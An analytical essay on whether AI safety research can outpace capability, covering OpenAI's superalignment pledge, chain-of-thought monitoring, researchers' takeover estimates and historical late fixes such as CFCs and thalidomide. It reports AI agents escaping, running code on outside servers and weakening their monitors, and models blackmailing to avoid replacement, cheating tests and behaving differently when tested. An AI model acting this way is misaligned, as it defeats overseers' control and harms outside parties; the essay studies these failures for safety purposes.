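OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought. Its training rewards the results of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad ideas in it. As Astra showed, this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. Pachocki gives two reasons besides the model's greater control over what it writes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems that developers have to supervise, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes that monitors with access to the model's internal activity will make up for some of this.

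The evidence about future models is the weakest part. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training in new situations, and Pachocki doubts they will develop one soon without more powerful AI. They can run experiments instead. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples, often wrongly, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

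PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, while a strong model gets 90 per cent when trained on correct labels and 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model trained on weak labels has closed 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Researchers can calculate this measure only when they already have the correct answers. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks whose answers are difficult to judge, but made little progress.

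### The size of the field and OpenAI's four-year plan

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018. By 2025 there were about six times as many, which is growth of roughly 29 per cent a year. Such counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher, but the field is still a small fraction of AI research.

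OpenAI once promised to give safety research far more resources. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. A new team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI could then use vast computing power to run this system and have it work on aligning more capable ones.

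OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI had never defined the pledge clearly, so it could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

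Leike took the idea to Anthropic, and in September 2026 Pachocki said OpenAI's most urgent goal included an automated AI researcher that would help with alignment. He gave no date for solving the problem.

### What four researchers concluded in 2026

| Researcher | Date | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | January | 5–8 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, down from 40–50 per cent |
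| Yoshua Bengio | February | Does not know whether researchers will solve alignment in time |
| Jakub Pachocki | September | No laboratory is ready to keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| Paul Christiano | November | About an even chance of an AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can |

Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the most hopeful. His estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He used to fear that AI would resemble AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself and learned nothing about right and wrong. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing before training them to pursue goals. In *Alfour and davidad*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) argues that the best models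 have come to understand what it means to be good, and that this makes it much easier to get them to be good.

Alfour replied that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on how a question is worded and regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive users. He also said that his confidence had returned partly because of long conversations with language models, which are weak evidence because the models are trained to give answers people like. His estimate of 5–8 per cent is for the risk of extinction. In another dialogue, Vals and davidad, he says he does not want recognisably human institutions to keep control of the distant future, so someone who does want that should expect a higher risk of failure.

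Bengio thinks safeguards are falling behind. He told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Pachocki had newer evidence, including the July breakout, and his doubts about monitoring are based on his own company's models. He thinks the best reason to keep building more capable AI quickly is that defenders will need it against other people's AI, but he does not think this justifies racing ahead whatever the consequences.

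Christiano gave the most detailed warning, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November. He considers the risk of an AI takeover over the next three years high, even with realistic government action. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself.

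He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that some cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July breakout followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

Christiano's other reason is speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that on a test made of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, AI systems completed under 2 per cent acceptably a year ago and about 40 per cent now. Christiano also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, which is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power but attracts far more investment,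 according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He puts the chance that AI research will keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data.

These estimates are personal judgements, and they change quickly. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. By late November, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's interview summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz shares much of Christiano's alarm but lists several ways such an incident could end without a takeover. For instance, agents pursuing a high score might stop once they have it.

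### The case for hope

In early 2025, Leike was worried because models trained heavily by trial and error were lying and tampering with tests, and many would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Over the next six months, fairly simple changes to the training data and rewards greatly reduced this behaviour. Blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and stayed there. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

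This evidence proved limited in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests despite a near-zero rate of another kind of misbehaviour. The stakes also rise as models become more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, describes models as becoming better aligned, but not by enough to match those stakes.

Still, developers can learn from these failures while they are small. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He told Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and recover. He also thinks that progress has been smooth and that new models are too expensive to build for any of them to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Researchers also produce failures on purpose, for example by training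 a small model to deceive and then checking whether their methods can detect and correct the deception.

Leike's main hope is that AI will do much of the research. He thinks people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. Supervisors could read and check the model's work because it would be at about the human level in a field they know well. If people could eventually have solved the rest of the problem, the model could too. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running many standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts.

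Much of this argument depends on checking, and a reader commenting on Leike's essay explains why that may be difficult. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and a closely related model that reviews the work may miss it too. Risky judgements also occur throughout a project, such as what to plot and which odd result to follow up, so checking only the final answer isn't enough.

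Current models have tendencies that would cause such errors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that trial-and-error training discourages a model from pointing out flaws in its own work, since that would lower its score. Transformer compares the danger to the effect of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease, which contained signs of fraud but influenced research for nearly twenty years. With AI doing the experiments, a field could go equally far in the wrong direction within months. Using models from several companies would only partly reduce the danger, because those models learn from much of the same text.

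Another reason for hope, independent of alignment, is that AI may spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a new AI method affects the world only after companies have turned it into products and people have reorganised their work to use them. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Hospitals and power companies adopt new tools even more cautiously. If AI follows this pattern, society has decades to find and correct the technology's faults.

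This argument is persuasive for harms from ordinary use, such as those from a bad diagnostic tool, which a hospital can test on a few wards first. Slow adoption gives little protection against an accident inside an AI company. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into its servers. AI companies are also adopting their own tools very fast. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Slow adoption elsewhere would not slow research that depends mainly on those companies' own staff, agents and computers.

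### When trial and error fails

Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people will probably survive AI if this process works for alignment, so in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) he looked for cases in which it would not. AI abilities could jump so suddenly that developers would have to get the first dangerous system right on their first try. An AI system could also behave well in order to deceive its testers.

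He was more interested in problems that arise without a sudden jump or deliberate deception. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works. People realise only later that the design also makes it easy to build a bomb. The generator passes every test because nobody thought to check for that risk. Training on human approval can make this worse, since it rewards a model for removing the problems people notice and hiding the rest.

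Milder versions of some of these conditions appeared in 2026. Models recognise tests, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat better. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for weeks before anyone understood what was happening, but people did find out, and the next model was better. Trial and error therefore worked in the July case, but it worked late and harmed other people. That is worse than Garriga-Alonso's picture but better than Wentworth's.

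Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can experiment only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work afterward, under conditions nobody has been able to test. If those methods fail, in their view, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

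The claim depends on there being a fairly definite point at which failure becomes irreversible. If several companies have systems of similar strength, and each new one is only slightly better, a single rogue system might meet effective resistance. That protection is weaker than it seems, because a developer runs thousands of copies of the same model, and they can all fail together. In July, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. Even if the point of no return is blurred, a gradual loss of control could pass it before anyone noticed.

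Almost by definition, nobody can safely test a system that is in a position to take over. Researchers can try to imitate that position by giving a weaker model a fake opportunity to escape. They learn something from the test only if the model is fooled, and models are becoming harder to fool.

The most important question is how much researchers can learn from experiments before the first critical attempt. Christiano gave the strongest reply on this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), which responded to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he rejected the idea that researchers can learn little before then. In his view, they can study small failures, compare methods and see which ones hold up as models grow. He also expected AI to contribute a great deal to alignment research before it improved itself beyond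 human control. He thought people could judge that research, because in most fields checking a good idea is much easier than coming up with it.

Engineers sometimes succeed at the first real attempt after enough rehearsal. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first try, two months after the Apollo 10 crew had practised everything except the final descent. But the Moon's gravity was the same for the rehearsal and the landing, whereas an AI system may behave differently once it is no longer being tested. OpenAI's repairs gave mixed results on this point, since Astra behaved well in one simulation and badly in another.

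Models now help with safety research and researchers do learn from failures, which supports Christiano's view that AI can be useful. He is now alarmed mainly because there may be so little time to learn. If AI research speeds up sharply, several generations of models could pass in the time researchers need to understand one. He also expects training on human feedback to break down at some point, and he puts his own centre's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50 per cent, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that failure is nearly certain, but they have shown why a good record with weaker models is not enough.

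### A race between two speeds

A small model shows what matters in this race. Suppose safety research needs N more years of work at today's speed, and dangerous capability needs M. AI then speeds up safety research by a factor s and capability research by a factor c. Safety arrives first only if

N/s < M/c

which is the same as s/c > N/M. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Illustration | N | M | s | c | Safety ready after | Dangerous capability after | Result |
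|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps both equally | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 years | 2 years | Safety 1 year late |
| AI helps safety more | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 years | 2 years 8 months | Safety 8 months early |
| AI helps capability more | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 years | 1 year | Safety 1 year late |

When AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the order in which they finish stays the same, so safety research that was behind stays behind, although the gap gets shorter. In the last row, safety research would have finished a year ahead at today's speed, but it finishes second because AI speeds up capability research more. A pause in capability research adds its length to the right-hand side of the inequality. Any pause longer than a year would let safety research finish first in the first and third cases, provided it kept its speed during the pause.

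The evidence for the real values of s and c is rough. Around November 2025, managers in alignment research told Leike in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, the tools multiply each person's output by 1.33. The 10 per cent answer gives 1.11. That suggests s was between 1.1 and 1.3 at the time, and it is probably higher with the models of late 2026. For c, Christiano said, in the interview Mowshowitz summarised, that data from Anthropic and METR were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over 6 to 12 months. The first figure measures staff output and the second measures overall progress, so one cannot simply be divided by the other.

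Safety research may speed up less because more of it needs slow human checking. A capability researcher can often see from a test score whether an idea worked. A safety researcher has to ask whether a good score means that the model is safe or that it has learned to pass, and somebody has to read and think to find out. Suppose a share h of the work has to go at human speed and AI does the rest a times faster. Then the overall speed-up is

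s = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

If AI does its share of the work 10 times faster than people (a = 10), research that needs people for 10 per cent of the time speeds up 5.3 times, and research that needs them for 30 per cent speeds up 2.7 times. If each would take five years without AI, the first would take about 11 months and the second about 22. Even with infinitely fast AI, the second would speed up by no more than 3.3 times.

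Capability research also faces delays. Large training runs take time and chips, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Some safety work is also easy to score, including automated auditing and the experiments with weak supervisors. So s need not be much lower than c. But s will be much lower if developers cannot trust the AI systems doing the safety research, because people will then have to check more of it.

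The model leaves out a link between the two sides. AI can speed up safety research a great deal only once it is very capable, and by then developers have used up part of M. Leike's plan therefore needs a period in which models are good enough to do the research but not good enough to escape control. The faster capability grows, the shorter that period is. N may also grow, since each generation of models can bring new problems.

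### Differential technology development

If the order of arrival matters more than the overall speed, people can try to change the order. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In the model, this raises s/c. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes several ways to do it. People can make the dangerous technology itself safer, as alignment research tries to do, or build defences against it, as Project Glasswing does for software. They can also develop a less dangerous substitute. For example, instead of a general agent with internet access, they can develop a specialised model that predicts protein shapes.

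AI companies have some choice in what they speed up. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort but prioritizes automating AI research and alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on that essay, would prefer models that are better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving themselves. He notes that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving AI system need very similar abilities, so OpenAI can hardly build one without coming close to the other.

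The main practical difficulty is that safety research overlaps with work that makes models more capable. Training on human feedback began as alignment research, but it also turned language models into products that attracted enormous investment. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because of advances in reasoning that made models more capable. Work that mainly helps people check models, such as finding out why models recognise tests or building monitors that read their internal activity, is safer because it does less to make models more powerful. However, a developer that trusts its checks may feel free to go faster.

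Stephen Casper goes further and opposes research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview with Shapira, he supports a pause but worries less about extinction than about a few companies controlling extremely powerful AI. An obedient system would serve those companies well. Leike similarly concedes that it would be easy to make a malicious version of Claude with the same skills. This is a good reason to combine alignment research with limits on who can direct the systems, but not to stop the research. An AI system that nobody can direct would also endanger the public, and Casper's objection hardly applies to tests that show when a model is unsafe.

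Giving safety research more money and computing power is the simplest way to change the ratio. OpenAI tried this with its promise of 20 per cent, which failed partly because nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. A better pledge would state the share for each year, define which work counts as safety research and let an outside auditor see the records.

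## What separates the late fixes that worked from those that did not

Safety research is a bottleneck for AI because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe. But in several older cases, people had a technical answer long before they used it. The Franklin Institute finished its boiler experiments 15 years before Congress passed a law that worked, and signed records for internet routes have been available since 2011. Much of the difference between the fixes that worked and those that did not must therefore come from something other than knowledge.

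### The eight cases side by side

In the table, the first interval runs from the first clear warning to the first rule, standard or decision that had a real effect. The second interval runs from that point until the harm fell or the fix reached most of what it was meant to protect.

| Case | Warning to rule | Rule to result | Who had to agree | Substitute | Harm visible | Installed base within reach | Harm reversible |
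|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 36 years | 1–4 years | Congress | Safer fittings | Yes | Yes | Not for victims, but local |
| CFCs | 13 years | 9–23 years; ozone recovers around 2066 | Every country, few producers | For some uses | Only with instruments | New gas yes, old refrigerators no | Mostly, over decades |
| Nuclear weapons (treaty) | 25 years | Partial; ten countries have had the bomb | Rival powers, then most countries | None | Yes | No | No |
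| Internet security | 22 years for routing, 30 for encryption | Unfinished after 15 and 2 years | About 75,000 networks | Yes | Outages yes, spying no | Slowly | Outages yes, spying no |
| OpenAI's repairs | 8 weeks | 6 weeks, then a second escape | One company | Existing safeguards | Only in its logs | Yes | Mostly, this time |
| Project Glasswing | Almost none | Unfinished after 7 months | One company, then each maintainer | Patches | Not before an attack | Partly | Not after a break-in |
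| Published AI models | Under 2 weeks | Never, for copies already out | One company before release, every user after | Hosted or weaker models | Rarely | No | No |
| New AI laws | No rule after 138 days | – | Congress and the president, or each state | Isolated testing | Once disclosed | Company servers only | Unknown |

The intervals in the table depend on the starting date chosen. Invention & Technology dates the first discussion of high-pressure steamboat engines in Congress to 1824, when a resolution on them failed for lack of time and information. The delay is 28 years if counted from that discussion, rather than 36. The table may also overstate the effect of rules. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the federal government's research on boilers may have done more for safety than its laws.

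### What goes with success

Fixes spread fastest when a few organisations could change nearly everything in use. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single technology. Federal inspectors reached steamboats within about four years, while factory boilers needed a decision from each state, and the last states took more than 90 years. President Kennedy ordered locks for American bombs 18 months after a congressional committee saw the problem, but governments took 23 years to agree on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Browser makers put new encryption into most people's browsers within a few years, while signed route records took 13 years to cover half of all internet routes. Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 reached every user on the day the model returned, but Z.ai cannot repair the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded.

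The people who made the successful fixes also had more time. One boiler explosion did not make the next more likely, and the ozone layer could probably have absorbed several more decades of CFCs before collapsing. But the 1946 plans had about three years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and OpenAI had 46 days before its agents ran code at Hugging Face. The successful fixers had more time because of the technology they were dealing with, not because of anything they did.

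Visible harm made less difference than one might expect. Boilers exploded in public for 36 years before Congress passed an effective law, and the destruction of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of nuclear weapons. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning, yet governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible 13 years after the first warning.

Whether people outside the industry can measure the harm may matter more. British scientists measured the ozone loss with their own instrument, so the chemical companies could dispute the cause but not hide the loss. Bommasani and colleagues write that tobacco companies, by contrast, suppressed independent research, which weakened state policy. They do not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but they recommend that outsiders verify the companies' claims. Most of the evidence about the July breakout came from OpenAI's own records,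 and the company decided how long outside investigators could study them.

A substitute makes a fix easier but does not ensure that anyone adopts it, as the slow spread of signed route records shows. With CFCs, the treaty came before some of the substitutes, including the main one used in refrigerators.

Three cases do not fit the pattern well. The CFC treaty needed the consent of many governments, yet WMO notes that it became one of the few treaties every country has ratified. The small number of producers explains part of this, and the fund for poorer countries probably explains more. The United States owned all the weapons that were to get coded locks, but it took more than 20 years to fit them, partly because its own commanders had doubts. OpenAI could reach every copy of its models and had a motive to repair its systems quickly, but another agent still escaped 23 days after the company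 restarted its largest training run. The company had not found every gap in the environments where its models ran.

### Thalidomide and the drugs already on sale

Two cases from outside the table help test this pattern. The first began with the thalidomide disaster, which mostly happened outside the United States. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in other countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Since 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required evidence that new drugs were safe. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence too weak and refused to approve the drug, despite heavy pressure from the company on her and her superiors.

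By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, cases worldwide eventually numbered in the thousands. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge. The United States avoided a larger disaster because it already required drugs to be checked before they were sold.

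Congress passed a stronger drug law on 10 October 1962, only about a year after the link between thalidomide and birth defects became known. It was already discussing a bill because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. Congress dropped his price controls, but it required companies to show through controlled trials that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. It also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not intervene within 60 days. The public outcry was about thalidomide's safety, but it helped to pass a requirement that drugs be effective.

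The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years reviewing about 3,400 drugs with 16,000 approved uses. They found that only 12 per cent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on these findings, and companies often demanded hearings or went to court. By 1984 it had completed 98 per cent of the work and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

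The remaining cases have taken more than 40 further years. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision, published on 27 May 2026, on tablets that combine oestrogens and androgens. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and companies may keep selling the drugs until the proceedings end.

This case fits the pattern in one respect, since a single agency, the FDA, had authority over every manufacturer and finished nearly all of the review. But it took 22 years to get that far with the old drugs. Each could stay on the market until the FDA finished, so its maker had a reason to prolong the review, and the delay harmed patients. With a new drug, delay costs the company money, because it can't sell the drug until it proves that the drug works. The two AI bills before the House in late 2026 would treat AI models more like the old drugs, because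 a company could continue until an official ordered it to stop.

### Asilomar and limits set before any known harm

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one species and insert it into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a gene that caused disease or cancer, then escape. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended that most of the work go ahead under strict conditions.

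In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into binding guidelines for the laboratories it supported. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory. At the highest, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also called for bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less.

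NIH soon began to loosen the guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces the main steps:

- December 1978: NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments and created a procedure for further changes.
- January and November 1980: NIH lowered them again and required less advance notice.
- July 1981: NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies.
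- April 1982: NIH loosened the rules further but kept them mandatory for institutions it funded.

David Baltimore, who had joined Berg's call for a pause, was by then proposing to make the guidelines voluntary. The NIH advisory committee rejected the idea by 17 votes to 3. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had produced millions of altered cell lines over ten years and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

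The limits slowed research, although the delay seems to have been modest. In the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, estimates that they delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them. Once they had one, NIH changed them about every three months. Fredrickson complained that the early limits had hampered experiments that could have measured the risk. This is a serious problem for any early rule, because the rule can block the evidence that would show it to be unnecessary. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 revision eased the problem by suggesting that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

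The guidelines are still in force after half a century, but NIH keeps changing them. In 2019 it ended its national committee's review of individual trials that insert genes into patients. In August 2026 it published a draft replacement for the guidelines (*Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*) and took comments until 19 October. The draft would also cover natural germs and toxins, and would let a single committee member approve some kinds of low-risk work (NIH, 2026). The government has meanwhile become stricter about the most dangerous experiments. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that a White House policy of July 2026 restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more harmful.

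Asilomar fits the pattern too. The researchers were a small group, and few laboratories were using the technique when the limits began. Most of the researchers depended on federal grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients in 1980 without authorisation, NIH penalised him through his funding. Congress never extended the rules to private companies, although members introduced 16 bills in 1977 alone. Most companies followed the rules voluntarily.

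The public did part of this work. Issues in Science and Technology treats Asilomar as a small part of a much longer public process. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a board of residents question scientists from Harvard and MIT for months, then adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. The rules did not drive the work away, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

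Attempts to repeat Asilomar have gone less well. Vermeer notes that a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite rules against such work, and that other researchers had known about it. AI companies ignored a 2023 call for a pause, he adds, and so did some of the people who had signed it. He attributes the success of the 1970s to a small field whose researchers agreed on the risks. AI is a much larger field, and its leading companies do not depend on government grants.

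Nobody can tell whether the Asilomar limits prevented an accident, since the danger may never have existed. But early limits can be loosened quickly when the evidence changes. NIH removed most of its restrictions within six years, whereas the FDA needed 22 years to review most of the older drugs. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of early limits, because the scientists were eager to loosen the rules and sat on the committees that could do it, while patients taking a useless drug often did not know it was useless.

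### How the choice of cases can mislead

Two more famous cases agree, but this is weak support because famous cases are an unusual sample. People remember a technology when it kills many people at once or when somebody solves the problem impressively, and they tend to forget slow failures. The lie detector, for example, dates from 1921, and within two years American courts were rejecting its results because scientists did not generally accept the method. Issues in Science and Technology reports that employers were still giving more than a million tests a year in the early 1980s. Congress did not ban most private employers from using them until 1988. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also missing from the table, although they are well known, and both would make the record of late fixes look worse.

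Eight cases are also too few for seven features. Suppose that none of the features had anything to do with success, and that each case got a yes or a no for each one by the toss of a coin. A given feature would still line up with the outcome, in one direction or the other, in at least seven of the eight cases about 7 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the seven features would do so is

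1 − (1 − 18/256)⁷ ≈ 0.40

A pattern this neat could therefore easily be an accident. Comparisons within a single technology deserve more weight, because they make it easier to check the main explanation against others. But they are not clean experiments either. Kennedy's order, for example, covered a few thousand American weapons, while the treaty called for countries to give up the bomb altogether.

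A more basic difficulty is survivorship bias, which affects the whole table as well as the record of nuclear war. Nobody could investigate a collapse of the whole world the way outsiders can investigate the collapse of an island society. If many worlds each developed eight dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 1 per cent chance of destroying its world, about 92 per cent of the worlds would survive. If the chance were 10 per cent, about 43 per cent would. Survivors in both groups would look back on eight dangers, none of them fatal, and could learn little from that history about which group they were in.

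The record also leaves out technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, which makes it look too gloomy. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected examples. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

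Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because an unbuilt weapon leaves few traces, and later generations assume the weapon would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes right, since governments also cancelled projects that cost too much or had no clear use. He doubts that the record transfers easily to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, but AI companies can sell each new model. Still, leaving these cases out would suggest that society can only choose how to repair a technology after building it.

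### Where AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI differs from the historical cases in four ways, and they do not all make a late fix harder.

**AI models are easy to copy.** Making CFCs required a factory, but anyone with a hard drive can copy a published model. The closest precedent is encryption software. From the late 1970s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Vermeer finds that determined users got it anyway, and the government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical report in 1996. The controls also led companies to build deliberately weak versions for export, and researchers were still finding security flaws connected with this practice in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns against policies that depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

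That warning applies better to published models than to unpublished ones. A good programmer can write an encryption program from a public description, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model without enormous computing power, and its weights may exist only on one company's servers. Easy copying also helps developers repair the models they host more quickly.

**AI improves within months.** Steamboat boilers changed little in a year, so annual inspections were frequent enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit of an AI company may become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing its models and software. It recommends that findings expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. Rivals also catch up quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between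 American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that giving up safety rules gives a country only a brief lead. Late fixes are also harder when rivals catch up this fast, because a safeguard that one company adopts soon covers only some of the systems with the same abilities.

**AI may act against the fix.** People have long evaded safety rules. Steamboat engineers overloaded safety valves, foam makers used banned CFCs and Iraq hid laboratories from inspectors. But the boilers and gases themselves did not adjust to being inspected. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but this takes many generations. An AI model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and some of OpenAI's agents weakened the systems that were monitoring them. Inspectors therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as its owner, is misleading them.

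**AI can help to build the fix**, which a boiler could not. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws in weeks, and AI models now write much of the code for safety research. People can check the results only so fast, which limits this help, as the queue of unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing shows.

In the timing condition, fast improvement shortens H, the time available, and a model that behaves well only during tests lengthens D, the time needed to notice a danger. Easy copying can make S, the spreading stage, either very short or endless. AI's help mostly shortens B, the building stage, and does much less to shorten A, the time people need to agree. This matters because agreement took longer than any later stage for steamboats and for the new encryption, and more than a decade for CFCs.

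### Whether every technology looks exceptional at first

A sceptic can reply that people said similar things about earlier inventions. President Truman, speaking of the atom, called Americans trustees of a "new force", and the biologists of 1974 thought they might be creating new diseases. Only eight years later, Johnson wrote that many people considered the early estimates of the risk exaggerated. On this view, AI is causing the alarm that new technologies usually cause, and ordinary testing, regulation and repair will be enough.

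The reply is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that AI is unlike anything before it. But people have misjudged new technologies in both directions, so first impressions are poor evidence either way. Manufacturers sold CFCs as the safe alternative to poisonous refrigerants, and thalidomide as a safer sedative than the older drugs. Nuclear weapons were exceptional, and governments would have made a terrible mistake if they had treated them as larger ordinary bombs.

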